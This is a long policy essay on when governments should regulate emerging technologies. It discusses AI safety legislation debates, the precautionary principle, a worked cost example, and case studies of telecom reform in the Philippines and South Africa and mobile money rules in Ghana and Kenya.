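The two sides are now close on information duties. Bommasani and his co-authors' 2024 article also called for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, but Casper and colleagues complained that it gave regulators no particular role in any of these. Members of Bommasani's group have since asked lawmakers to make the large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices to both the public and governments, and to protect outsiders who test models in good faith. They also acknowledge that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used uncertainty to block action. The sides still differ over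 how much evidence a government needs before it limits what companies may build. Dickinson, who would avoid most technology-specific statutes, is further from both.

Experts and governments can narrow the remaining gap by agreeing on a response before the evidence arrives. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described this idea during the debate over SB 1047. They would agree that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place. For instance, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to prevent even a determined user from getting that advice and terrorists from stealing the model. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on the protections it would need.

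The newsletter's writer wanted the law to require companies to adopt and follow plans of this kind, but he thought it was too soon to write specific triggers into statute because nobody yet knew which capabilities to look for or how to test for them. He also warned that if legislators start work only when a model crosses the line, and then need 24 months to pass a law, they may be too late. Under this scheme, the protections never start if a test misses the capability.

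### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is meant for threats where clear evidence of harm may come too late or not at all. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the principle. Versions differ mainly in how much scientific uncertainty is enough to prompt authorities to act.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), is fairly weak. The threatened damage must be "serious or irreversible", the measures must be cost-effective, and states are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities". A government may still decline to act because a measure would cost too much or would not work, but not merely because the science is unfinished. Principle 11 warns that environmental standards which suit some countries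 may impose unwarranted economic and social costs on others, particularly developing countries, so both principles are relevant to a ministry copying a foreign rule on precautionary grounds.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for applying the principle. Officials first identify the possible harm. Scientists then evaluate it as completely as they can and state how uncertain they are. Officials may invoke the principle only if that evaluation leaves the risk unsettled. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is a political matter, and the Commission accepted that "the right answer may be not to act". If officials do act, the measure must be proportionate to the protection they want and consistent with how they treat similar risks. They must weigh the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and review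 the measure as the science develops. They should also be able to decide who must produce the missing evidence.

In its guidance on the precautionary principle, the European Commission rejected the pursuit of zero risk but thought a total ban might sometimes be the only possible response. It also counted funding research and warning the public as precautions. The guidance was partly intended to stop governments from using the principle as a cover for protecting their own producers.

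A strong argument against waiting is that some harms appear only ten or twenty years after people are exposed, or in later generations. A government can reduce such a risk only at the time of exposure, so proof that arrives after twenty years can protect people from then on, but not those already exposed.

This procedure is closer to the evidence-first approach than their reputations suggest, since it begins with a scientific evaluation and the measure can be undone in light of later science. The Commission differed from that approach on what to do in the meantime. It held that a lack of proof of cause and effect should not justify doing nothing, and that officials should take account of minority scientific views if the scientists who hold them are credible.

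In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (2003) describes a strong version of the principle. Whoever creates a potential risk must carry the burden of proof, and governments must regulate the activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. In a shorter article from the Cato Institute, Sunstein adds that the strong version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

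European law requires producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives to show that their products are safe, according to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the European Union's legal website, EUR-Lex. For other products, consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, though officials may shift the burden of proof to the producer case by case.

### Sunstein's objection and the replies

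Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no direction. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between".

If a central bank had applied the strong version of the precautionary principle to mobile money in 2008, it would have had to stop the service, because the service might have unsettled the banks and nobody could prove it wouldn't. But a ban would have left people carrying cash that thieves could take, and nobody could have proved that this was safer, so the principle would have ruled out the ban too.

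Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein has misdescribed the strong version. He says it requires firms to research the risks of their products before harm occurs, but does not demand the removal of all risk or ignore trade-offs. Drug regulation supports his view. Companies must show that a drug is safe enough before they sell it, yet regulators approve many drugs with side effects because the benefits outweigh them.

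A system that shifts the burden of proof to firms can avoid the paralysis Sunstein warns about. But regulators in that system still decide by weighing risks and benefits, which Sunstein accepts. Shifting the burden also works best where firms can meet it. A drug company can run a trial, but no company can run a trial of a technology that may change a whole economy, so if neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses.

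Another reply is to keep the threshold that the strong version drops and apply the principle only to catastrophic or irreversible harm. If only one option risks such harm, the principle gives a reason to avoid it. In the mobile money case neither option risks such harm, so officials would weigh the ordinary risks. The threshold doesn't help when both options risk catastrophe. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power to avoid a reactor accident may burn more coal and add to climate change.

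The Commission's proportionality test addresses a different part of the objection, the assumption in Sunstein's paradox that the principle can only forbid. Officials can also require testing, set a provisional limit or warn the people most exposed. These measures also carry risks, but usually smaller ones.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the precautionary principle to the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to act. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, but assume it is not zero.

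Almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero, so acting on any nonzero chance of harm would lead to the paralysis of the strong precautionary principle. The argument for acting on a plausible threat therefore has to rest on the size of the possible harm. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration establishes only that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Someone would still have to name a measure and show that it is worth its cost.

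### A worked example

An invented example shows how much each part of the disagreement matters. Suppose a new technology will cause either $100 million in harm or none if nobody restrains it, and let *p* be the probability that the harm is real.

A fixed early law costs 6 whether or not the harm is real, mostly because useful products arrive late or not at all. If the harm is real, which has probability *p*, the law prevents most of it but leaves harm costing 20. The expected cost of passing the law is therefore 6 + 20*p*.

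If lawmakers wait, they find out whether the harm is real, and they lose nothing if it isn't. If it is, they pass a late law, which adds a loss of only 3 because they now know what to target. By then, though, people depend on the technology, and 70 units of the harm happen anyway. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 73*p*.

The early law is better when 6 + 20*p* is less than 73*p*, that is, when *p* is above 6/53, or about 11 percent. If *p* is 5 percent, the early law costs 7 on average and waiting costs 3.65. If *p* is 30 percent, the early law costs 12 and waiting costs 21.9. Lawmakers should therefore act well before the harm is more likely than not, though acting on every conceivable threat would mostly waste money.

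This result depends on how much worse the late law does. If a late law also left only 20, waiting would cost 23*p*, less than the early law at any probability. The early law is worth passing here only because some of the harm becomes irreversible.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered land that people can either preserve or permanently develop. If people will know more later, preserving the land has extra value because it keeps the choice open, and even someone indifferent to risk should count that value. The argument also applies to laws, because a statute that nobody can repeal closes off choices too.

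Suppose lawmakers can repeal the early law halfway through. They incur a cost of 3 now, learn whether the harm is real, and incur the other 3 only if it is. The expected cost is 3 + 23*p*, which is lower than the expected cost of waiting once *p* is above 6 percent. Being able to repeal the law nearly halves the probability of harm needed to justify acting early.

The same calculation can include an information duty. If the duty costs 1 and lets lawmakers learn the truth sooner, so that a late law leaves harm of 40 instead of 70, the expected cost is 1 + 43*p*.

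| Option | Cost if there is no harm | Cost if the harm is real | Beats waiting when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then pass a late law | 0 | 73 | – |
| Fixed early law | 6 | 26 | 11% |
| Early law with repeal halfway | 3 | 26 | 6% |
| Information duty, then a late law | 1 | 44 | 3% |

When *p* is between about 3 and 10 percent, the best policy on these numbers is to require information and leave the product alone. Bommasani's group and Casper and colleagues roughly agree on this policy. Once *p* passes 10 percent, the repealable early law becomes cheaper than the information duty.

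In practice, lawmakers don't know the value of *p*. Experts don't have to agree on a figure if their estimates all fall on the same side of the break-even point. If the estimates run from 1 to 30 percent, they fall on both sides, but the lawmaker can still compare the possible mistakes. At 1 percent, the fixed early law costs about 5.5 more than waiting. At 30 percent, waiting costs 9.9 more than the law. A lawmaker who most wants to avoid the larger mistake would pass the law unless it cost more than about 8.

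The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the probability of danger from human-level AI are not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate them. If they are right, nobody can do this calculation for that danger. But a government that waits is still acting as though *p* were low, whether or not it estimates *p*.

Under deep uncertainty, the other figures in the example are in doubt too. The example assumes that the early law targets the right harm. The British MPs who complained about cars in 1908 were concerned about dust and worn-out roads, and could not have foreseen lead in petrol. If the early law leaves 60 units of harm instead of 20, the break-even probability rises from 11 to 46 percent, and if it leaves 90, waiting is better at any probability. For an unfamiliar technology, the risk of targeting the wrong harm may be a better reason to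 hesitate than a low *p*.

Very large harms, by contrast, strengthen the case for acting early. If all the harms are a hundred times bigger and the laws cost the same, a fixed early law is better than waiting once *p* is above about 0.12 percent. Druzin and colleagues need this kind of reasoning, but it assumes that a law able to prevent most of a catastrophe costs no more than one able to prevent most of an ordinary harm, which is hard to believe.

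Officials may also fail to repeal an unnecessary law. Dickinson writes that changing a rule takes American agencies so much analysis, review and likely litigation that they increasingly avoid rulemaking. Companies that have paid to comply may prefer to keep a law that hinders new competitors. If officials repeal the unnecessary law only half the time, its break-even point rises from 6 percent to nearly 9 percent. If they never repeal it, the break-even point returns to 11 percent.

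## What happened when states wrote telecommunications rules before the market existed?

In the early 1990s many governments in developing countries and eastern Europe were preparing to sell their state telephone companies. Western advisers often urged them to sell quickly, expecting that the institutions a market needs would develop after the sale. Others thought a government should first create a regulator, separate from the telephone company, with power over prices, licences and the connections between networks. That regulator would exist before any private owner had overcharged a customer or shut out a rival.

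### Regulator first or sale first

The economist Scott Wallsten tested which advice was better in *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (1999), using the record of these reforms in 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. His fixed-effects regressions compare each country with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything that never changes, such as terrain. Privatising the telephone company was associated with fewer main lines per person and less capacity to connect new ones. Where a government combined privatisation with an independent regulator, capacity rose. Competition, measured by mobile operators that the old company did not own, was associated with more main lines, more payphones and cheaper local calls. Wallsten therefore warned that granting even a temporary monopoly might delay better service.

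Wallsten (2002), in *Does sequencing matter*, found that countries which set up a separate regulator before privatising had more investment in telecommunications, more fixed lines and more mobile phones than countries which did not. Investors also paid more for the companies, which he attributes to buyers wanting a discount when they can't tell which rules they will face. This counts against the worry that early rules scare investors away. However, a high price is an ambiguous sign, because buyers also pay more for a company with a guaranteed monopoly, at its customers' expense.

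These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A government that creates a regulator first may also have better courts, or a telephone company that investors already wanted. Fixed effects remove such differences only if the differences stay constant over time. If a new government ends inflation, opens the economy and creates a regulator within the same two years, the regulator's estimated effect will include part of the effect of the other changes. Gasmi and Recuero Virto, in *The determinants and impact of telecommunications reforms in developing countries*, took up this problem with data on 86 countries from 1985 to 1999, studying both what led governments to adopt reforms and how many lines followed.

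Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli (2017), in *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance*, tried to correct for it in 17 countries of the Middle East and North Africa between 1995 and 2010. Their two-stage method predicts the order of reforms from outside conditions, then relates the predicted order to phone service. This works only if those conditions affect phone service solely through the order of reforms, which is hard to believe, especially of economic conditions. They found that creating the regulator before privatising improved access but raised fixed-line prices. Creating it before introducing competition helped in the fixed market, where regulation partly substituted for competition, but not in the mobile market. They also cite research suggesting that income explains differences between these countries better than regulatory policy does.

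The evidence for creating a regulator early is therefore reasonably good for fixed lines and mixed for mobile ones, though the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. It also covers only regulators that governments actually set up, and reforms can stall after a law passes. Lebanon passed a law in 2002 that provided for the restructuring and sale of its telephone company, but political conflict was still holding up the sale fifteen years later.

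A government can create a regulator without predicting what kind of telephone people will want, but in the 1990s the Philippines and South Africa wrote such a prediction into their rules.

### The Philippine line quotas

In 1990 the Philippines had about one telephone line for every 100 people. Carlos-Salazar (2007), in *LIRNEasia Six Country Multi-component Study 2006-2007*, blames this on the Philippine Long Distance Telephone Company (PLDT), a private monopoly whose owners had close ties to successive presidents and no reason to expand. Fidel Ramos, who became president in 1992, wanted to break up the monopoly.

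His first step, Executive Order 59 of February 1993, required all authorised companies to interconnect so that one company's customers could call another's. PLDT had about 90 percent of subscribers and had long kept rivals small by refusing to connect calls. The highest fine for defying the regulator had been 200 pesos a day. The rule came after everyone in the industry had seen the harm it addressed.

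Executive Order 109, the Philippine government's *Policy to Improve the Provision of Local Exchange Carrier Service* (1993), followed in July. Its rationale was that the industry made its profits mainly on toll calls, and that these profits could pay for local lines. In September the regulator, the National Telecommunications Commission, set quotas. Any company that wanted to run an international gateway had to install at least 300,000 fixed lines within three years, and any that wanted to run a mobile network had to install at least 400,000 within five. Companies also had to provide at least one rural line for every ten urban lines.

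The regulator's staff found that all the new companies planned to build in the cities. So the regulator set up what was known as the service area scheme, which divided the country into eleven areas, shared them among eight companies, and paired profitable places with poor ones. Smart, for instance, got part of Metro Manila together with the provinces of the north-west.

Congress then passed Republic Act 7925 in March 1995. It confirmed competition and the cross-subsidy, and it cut the time for building to three years. Companies that missed the deadline could lose their authority to operate. The act was weaker on interconnection than the president's order. It left the regulator's role vague, although bills already before Congress had spelled it out. Carlos-Salazar attributes the omission to PLDT's lobbying and a senator's interests. Congress also did not give the commissioner a fixed term,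 so the president could still dismiss him at will.

By December 2000 the eight companies had installed about 3.4 million of the 3.7 million lines they were required to install, but customers had subscribed to only about 810,000 of them, fewer than one in four. Smart had installed 867,000 lines and had 117,000 subscribers. Four of the eight companies installed their required number of lines, and none met the rural ratio. Almost half the country's lines were in Metro Manila, which had 14 percent of the population, and only 844 of the 1,609 towns and cities had fixed-line service.

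Edgardo Cabarrios, a department head at the regulator, told The Philippine Star in *Government may scrap service area scheme for telephone firms* (2000) that officials judged compliance by the number of lines. Companies therefore built lines where customers were richest and neglected the unprofitable areas the scheme was meant to serve. But his deputy commissioner insisted that companies had always been required to build in specific places. Carlos-Salazar adds that if the companies had obeyed the rural rule, even more lines would have gone unused.

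The regulator's figures, in numbers per 100 people, suggest that mobile phones, which people usually blame for the idle lines, are only part of the explanation.

| Year | Fixed lines installed | Fixed lines in use | Mobile subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 1997 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1999 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 2000 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 2002 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 19.4 |
| 2005 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 41.3 |

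Most of the gap between lines installed and lines in use had opened by 1997, when fewer than two people in a hundred had a mobile phone. Even if every mobile phone owner had taken a fixed line instead, more than three-eighths of installed lines would still have had no customer. Some of those lines were new and might have sold later, but basic service cost 300 to 500 pesos a month, and fewer than a quarter of households could afford it. A household survey in 1993 could have shown roughly how few could. The telephone companies later complained that the regulator had never studied how demand and income related to the number of lines it required, and the regulator replied that they had agreed to the plan.

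No survey could have covered the later events. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 cut incomes. The fee that companies shared for each minute of an international call fell from a dollar to 38 cents, removing much of the money meant for local lines. In 1999 Globe, one of the eight companies, introduced prepaid mobile service with free text messages, so customers no longer needed to qualify for a monthly bill. The country had 33,800 mobile subscribers in 1991, two years before the scheme, and 34.8 million in 2005. Mobile phones were replacing the landlines that the scheme had required the companies to pay for. By 2000, Cabarrios said, the companies' mobile business was in effect subsidising those landlines.

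The law almost certainly influenced what companies built. Companies do not normally install four lines for every one they can sell, and hardly any would have done so without the licence condition. But competition seems to have led to more new lines than the quota did. PLDT, which was outside the eleven-area allocation and had to add only 300,000 lines, began expanding in the year the market opened. By 2000 it had installed 2.6 million lines, and customers were using about two-thirds of them.

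### Telkom's exclusive five years

South Africa passed its law three years later, when its lawmakers could already see mobile phones in use. The South African Parliament (1996) created an independent regulator and a Universal Service Agency in the Telecommunications Act, which the president signed that November. The aim was to bring telephones to the people whom apartheid had left without them. Under the Act, the state telephone company, Telkom, received a licence in May 1997 that gave it exclusive rights over public fixed-line service for five years. A week later the government sold 30 percent of Telkom to Thintana, a partnership of the American company SBC and Telekom Malaysia.

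In return, Telkom had to build 2.69 million new lines, 1.67 million of them in areas with poor service, connect 3,204 villages and install 120,000 payphones. Telkom's *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2003), filed so that the government could sell some of its Telkom shares in the United States, reports that the company fell 16,448 lines short of the total because in the last year it chose not to build where it would lose money. Telkom expected penalties of about 15 million rand, little more than 1 percent of the group's net profit for the year. The Mail & Guardian's *Telkom faces hefty fine for missing targets* (2002) reported that Telkom had built 110,000 more lines than required in underserved areas but connected 505 fewer villages than required.

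Telkom complied much better than the Philippine carriers and built in the right places, but few of the lines lasted. It disconnected 1.5 million lines in the year to March 2001 and another 1.1 million the year after, largely because customers in poor areas could not pay. It had built about 2.67 million lines in five years, while the number in service grew by 3 percent a year, a net gain of roughly 700,000. Some of the disconnected lines were old, so these figures don't show how many new ones survived. Telkom's experience still suggests that stricter enforcement would not have rescued the Philippine scheme, since Telkom put its lines where the government wanted them and still lost the customers.

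Lawmakers had granted Telkom its monopoly so that the profits would pay for service to the poor, but its prices helped drive poor customers off the network. *Another instance where privatization trumped liberalization*, by Horwitz and Currie, concludes that Telkom used its exclusive period to thwart competition and raised prices so far that it damaged the economy. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Study in botched reform* (2007), the paper blames the disconnections on high charges for installation, rental and calls, and on billing methods that did not suit rural areas. Telkom was also cutting the price of long-distance calls relative to local ones, to prepare for competition. A long-distance call cost 13 times as much as a local call in 1997 and less than three times as much in 2002. That change probably helped businesses more than township households with new lines.

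Meanwhile the number of mobile users rose from 1 million in March 1997 to 10.8 million in March 2002. Vodacom and MTN had held mobile licences since 1993. The technology journalist de Wet (2001), in *Five years of exclusivity and nothing to show for it*, recalled that nobody had expected their service to be "more than a toy for the rich". He thought many people whom Telkom had cut off had probably moved to prepaid mobile phones, which they could get even with a ruined credit record. In March 2010 Telkom had 4.3 million fixed-line customers, according to GSMA Intelligence. It was then launching its own mobile network, two years after selling its half of Vodacom.

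### Legislating institutions and legislating forecasts

A line quota writes a forecast into law, because it is useful only if households turn out to want fixed lines and can afford them. Licensing systems, interconnection duties and regulators remain useful across a wider range of outcomes because they give somebody the power to admit companies, settle disputes and change the terms later.

In both countries the institutional rules stayed useful for longer. The Philippine duty to interconnect covered all authorised companies, and the regulator's 1993 guidelines applied it to links by wire, radio, satellite or other means, so it held whichever kind of phone people chose. Carlos-Salazar credits that duty and the entry of new companies with the growth of the whole sector. Seven years after creating the line quotas, however, officials were discussing whether to replace them with a requirement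 for shared telephones in towns and villages. South Africa's 1993 mobile licences stayed in force while telecommunications law was completely rewritten, and the government reissued them in 2002. Networks that grew under such licences later carried mobile money in much of Africa.

A government has less to predict when it requires shared phones, because they do not depend on any one household paying a monthly bill. Vodacom's licence required it to provide 22,000 public telephones in underserved areas by June 1999. It met the target and had about 30,000 in service by 2002. If the Philippines had required a working telephone within reach of every village and left the choice of technology open, companies could have used radio to comply, though they might still have resisted the cost.

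South Africa is also the case that fits the claim about institutions least well. Its Act created a regulator before the government sold any of Telkom, which is the order Wallsten's results support, but the reform largely failed. Horwitz and Currie conclude that the government largely sabotaged the regulator. In 2000, ministers interfered in the award of a third mobile licence and had draft interconnection rules cancelled. In 2002, when the government was preparing to sell shares in Telkom, they pressed the regulator to approve higher Telkom prices. By the day its exclusive period ended, Telkom also had to have accounting systems ready to report its costs using a standard method, but the regulations setting out that method appeared ten weeks later.

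South Africa's telecommunications rules were weak from the start. SBC's head in South Africa told Horwitz and Currie that once SBC was the only bidder left, it sent its corporate legal team from San Antonio to help draft the Act. A confidential shareholders' agreement, which even the regulator did not see, then provided that Telkom and Thintana need not follow legislation that conflicted with it.

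A government department issued the mobile licences in 1993 under a 1958 postal law, before there was an independent regulator, and they did more for access than anything in the 1996 Act. The gains seem to have come from letting in two companies and connecting their calls. That agrees with Wallsten's finding that competition from mobile operators was strongly linked to better service, though competition was incomplete because Telkom owned half of Vodacom.

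Mobile phones also spread where institutions barely worked. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was at war, 88 percent of telephone customers in 2001 used mobile phones, compared with 65 percent in South Africa. Mobile phones could evidently overtake fixed lines without good rules. But the Congo had only 0.3 mobile customers per 100 people, while South Africa had 21. Income and peace account for much of that difference, and a comparison of two countries is not enough to measure how much the licensing rules added.

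The institutions that held up best were backed by a group that stood to lose if they failed. Smart and another new company, Bayantel, complained loudly when PLDT was slow to connect their calls, but the regulator, whose commissioner the president could dismiss, was slow to help them. South Africa's regulator faced a government that still owned about two-thirds of Telkom in 2002 and wanted a good price for its shares.

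## What happened when rules for mobile money came before the service, and after it?

Early telecommunications rules held up best where some group stood to lose if the rules failed. Ghana's 2008 guidelines on branchless banking put banks in charge of mobile money, and the banks had little to lose if it never caught on. Kenya's central bank had no such guidelines when Safaricom, the dominant mobile operator, asked in August 2006 to launch M-Pesa, a phone-based money transfer service. Six months later, the central bank sent a short letter allowing the launch. Kenya's service grew far faster than Ghana's, and CGAP concluded from Ghana's experience that policymakers may do better not to write rules in advance for such a young industry.

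### Ghana puts the banks in charge

Dela Selormey, a former head of supervision at the Bank of Ghana, explains the reasoning behind Ghana's guidelines in *Branchless Banking & Mobile Payments Regulatory Framework in Ghana* (2018). The guidelines treated payments and remittances as core banking services and phone companies as facilitators that supplied a platform, so only deposit-taking institutions could offer the service. Phone companies and banks could choose agents together, but only from formally registered businesses, and the Bank of Ghana had to approve them. People without a bank account could send at most 50 cedis at a time and 200 a day.

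Each service also had to include at least three banks. The Bank of Ghana, quoted by CGAP, explained that the many-to-many model "offers maximum connectivity and hence maximum outreach". The rules also tied mobile payments to e-zwich, a smart card run by a government entity. By the end of 2009, about 323,000 people had enrolled for the card, and fewer than a third of the cards held any money.

The three-bank rule gave each bank a reason to limit its spending. Suppose a bank spends 100 cedis recruiting shopkeepers as agents, and they bring in customers worth 240 cedis. A bank working alone gains 140. If three banks share the customers equally, the one that spent the money gets back 80 and loses 20, while its two competitors get 80 each without spending anything. One phone company had a partnership of nine banks, in which the bank that spent the money would get back about 27.

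Most banks had little interest in poor customers to begin with. In *Regulating on the Frontier* (Sawyer and Welch, 2018), a Fletcher School case study, bank executives say their strategy depended mainly on wealthy clients. One manager thought mobile money would become compelling if big companies demanded to pay salaries with it.

Banks could also make money from the service without working on it. Money in pooled bank accounts, known as the float, backed customers' electronic balances. According to CGAP's *How Ghana Set Its Rules on Interest Payment on E-Money Accounts*, the guidelines did not cover interest on this money, so the banks lent it out and kept the profit. The float was small at first but had reached nearly $100 million by July 2015.

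That left the phone companies to build the platforms, recruit the agents and pay for the advertising, although the law gave the customers and the agents to the banks. "We're building the industry but they'll own it," one senior manager told CGAP. A company that wanted to change its product had to persuade several reluctant banks. One company found only one partner bank that would pay interest on a mobile savings account. Phone companies also had to take their questions to the Bank of Ghana through their partner banks, so the regulator had little direct contact with the firms building the market.

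Elly Ohene-Adu, who headed the Bank's Banking Department when it replaced the guidelines, gave much the same account to GSMA. In 2008, she said, knowledge of mobile money's "benefits, potential impact, and associated inherent risks was low", and the Bank saw phone companies as agents for the banks. Most banks wanted only the float, and the few innovative ones would not share their work with competitors. Phone companies took over jobs that the rules reserved for banks, but they worked "under constant fear of being penalised" and so invested too little.

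The rules did not deliver the connectivity they were meant to bring. In an early study of the market, CGAP found that customers of one phone company could not send money to customers of another, and that few agents served more than one company. A phone company could satisfy the rules by signing up several banks, without linking its service to a rival's. Ghana connected the networks only in May 2018, almost three years after it dropped the many-to-many model.

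After three years about 350,000 Ghanaians were actively using mobile money, according to CGAP's *How Ghana Became One of Africa's Top Mobile Money Markets*. By then Tanzania, which had started a year earlier, had about 8 million active accounts. Tanzania has nearly twice as many people, so it had roughly twelve times as many active accounts per person. Registrations in Ghana were much higher than active use. In 2013 MTN, one of the phone companies, reported 3 million mobile money subscribers there, but they made only 1.5 million transactions a month.

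Yeboah's *Laying foundation for digital financial services* credits the guidelines with giving companies legal certainty when most countries had no rules for the service, and with teaching phone companies the basics of finance. Three phone companies did enter the market, which supports the point about legal certainty. But that certainty covered a business model the companies could not follow in practice, and once they departed from it, they were less secure than Safaricom, which had written permission.

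### Replacing the guidelines

CGAP, not the Bank of Ghana, first proposed a review, in 2011. The Bank had usually made such decisions alone, but this time it met the companies separately and together and asked them to comment on drafts. Officials who had visited Kenya came back recommending that non-banks be allowed to issue electronic money, though some senior decision-makers still wanted banks at the centre. Some of the largest banks fought the change. The process took four years, even though the Bank can rewrite payment rules without going to parliament or the president.

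The rules of July 2015 let a phone company set up a subsidiary to issue electronic money under the Bank's direct supervision. They dropped the many-to-many requirement and left companies to work out how to connect their services. They also introduced three kinds of account. A customer with little identification could open the most basic one, with a daily limit of 300 cedis (about $94), while full checks raised the limit to 5,000 cedis.

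Banks now had to pay interest on the float, and issuers had to pass at least 80 percent of that interest to customers. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, later accused the industry of violating that provision. In 2015, other countries were only beginning to adopt such rules, so the Bank was again writing a rule without much experience to draw on.

Transactions were already rising before the new rules, and so were active accounts.

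| Date | Active accounts in Ghana | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | about 150,000 | 2008 guidelines |
| July 2015 | over 4 million | 2008 guidelines, then their replacement |
| 2017 | over 11 million | 2015 guidelines |
| October 2026 | 27.1 million | 2019 statute |

The first two figures, from CGAP, imply that active accounts grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year under the old rules and slightly less than 2 under the new ones. Growth rates nearly always fall as a market fills up, and Ghana added far more accounts a year after 2015 than before. The figures don't show a clean break when the rules changed.

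CGAP thinks momentum built partly because companies expected the reform, which the Bank had been discussing with them for years. Ohene-Adu thought the new rules themselves had a large effect. "This was what the telcos were waiting for," she told CGAP. Vodafone held back from mobile money in Ghana until the new framework arrived, which supports her view.

The World Bank's Global Findex survey asks adults directly, which avoids the problem of dormant accounts. The share of adults in Ghana with a mobile money account rose from 13 percent in 2014 to 39 percent in 2017. Tanzania's share rose from 32 to 39 percent over the same period, so Ghana had caught up. Kenya had already reached 58 percent in 2014.

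The Parliament of Ghana's *Payment Systems and Services Act, 2019* (2019) then brought electronic money issuers under a consolidated statute. The most recent figures come from the central bank. According to Business & Financial Times' *Only 26.4m active mobile money accounts despite 85.8m registrations* (2026), fewer than a third of registered accounts were active in the three months to August 2026. Telecompaper's *Ghanaian mobile money transactions reach GHS 5 trillion* (2026) puts active accounts at 27.1 million in October. One person can hold several accounts, so these figures don't measure the share of adults who use mobile money.

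### Kenya's letter

Vodafone, the British company that part-owned Safaricom, originally designed M-Pesa with a British aid grant so that microfinance customers could receive and repay loans by phone. In the pilot, it proved hard to connect to the lenders' systems. The team then turned to money transfers from the towns to relatives in the countryside, which Kenyans already made in large numbers. If Kenya had legislated on the original plan, its law would have been about microfinance repayments.

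The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010) describes how the Central Bank of Kenya handled the request. The Alliance, a network of central banks, produced it in close collaboration with the Kenyan bank, so it is detailed but sympathetic to the bank. Officials worried about whether M-Pesa was banking, whether criminals could use it to launder money, and whether the technology would work.

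In January 2007 lawyers at Kenya's central bank concluded that M-Pesa was not banking. The Banking Act defined banking as taking deposits and lending or investing them at the bank's own risk. M-Pesa's customers swapped cash for electronic value that they controlled. The cash went into a trust account at a commercial bank, where Safaricom could not lend it or spend it on its own business. Neither Safaricom nor its customers earned interest.

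Ghana's central bank classified mobile money as core banking, so banks had to run it, while Kenya's decided that much the same service was not banking, which let a phone company run it without a banking licence.

The Kenyan opinion left a gap because no other law clearly covered the service. An amendment to the Central Bank of Kenya Act had given the central bank a general power to make policies promoting efficient payment systems, but nobody had tested how far this power extended to companies that were not banks. A payment systems bill was ready, but parliament gave it low priority. Officials at first meant to tell Safaricom only that the bill would apply once it passed. Safaricom wanted something firmer because Vodafone's investment was at stake.

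In February 2007 the acting governor signed a letter of no objection, a document in which a regulator states that it will not stop an activity, usually on conditions. The letter set four conditions. Safaricom had to protect customers against fraud, loss of money, loss of privacy and poor service; guard against money laundering; keep records and give them to the authorities in whatever format they asked for; and obey existing laws on its dealings with agents and customers.

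The letter left Safaricom to decide how to find agents and what to charge. Its third condition required Safaricom to give the central bank information, and the bank could ask for new kinds of data as it learned what mattered.

Before signing, the central bank had relied on a review of the system by Consult Hyperion, a British technology consultancy. The reviewers tested the encryption on customers' SIM cards, the security of the servers, the live backup and the reports the system could generate on every transaction. M-Pesa passed. But Consult Hyperion had also developed the software, so the review was not independent, even though it came from outside Safaricom.

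Safaricom launched M-Pesa in March 2007 and sent its first returns in June, when the service had 175,000 customers and 577 agents. After that the central bank received monthly figures on its volume and use. Officials met the company regularly, and Safaricom asked for approval before each extension, such as salary payments and school fees.

Officials learned from the returns that M-Pesa carried many payments but comparatively little money, which a rule written in 2006 could not have anticipated. In 2008 M-Pesa carried nearly 63 million payments, while the system for large transfers between banks carried about 300,000. Yet M-Pesa's payments were worth less than 1 percent as much as those large transfers. If M-Pesa had collapsed, millions of people could have lost small sums, but the country's payment system would probably have survived.

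### The audit of December 2008

By late 2008, Safaricom's M-Pesa had more than 4 million customers. Kenya's banks complained that Safaricom was doing what looked like banking without a banking licence, and that it could use shops as agents when they could not. Zain, the second-largest mobile operator, had applied in October to launch a service called Zap. It was still waiting for approval and thought the central bank favoured Safaricom.

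On 9 December the *Daily Nation* reported that the finance minister, John Michuki, had ordered the central bank to audit M-Pesa. "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well," he said. *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (Muthiora, 2015) attributes the order to pressure from the Kenya Bankers Association. So the loudest demand for rules came from M-Pesa's competitors, much as one would expect from the economist George Stigler's theory of regulation. The press also had reason for alarm, because pyramid schemes had recently cost many Kenyans their savings.

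The central bank could answer quickly because it already had the legal opinion, the systems review, about 18 months of returns and a September 2008 survey of about 3,000 customers. More than 80 percent of those customers were happy with the service. They complained mostly about agents running out of cash, and occasionally about attempted fraud or network failures. In January 2009 the bank published its case in a newspaper advertisement, and M-Pesa continued to operate.

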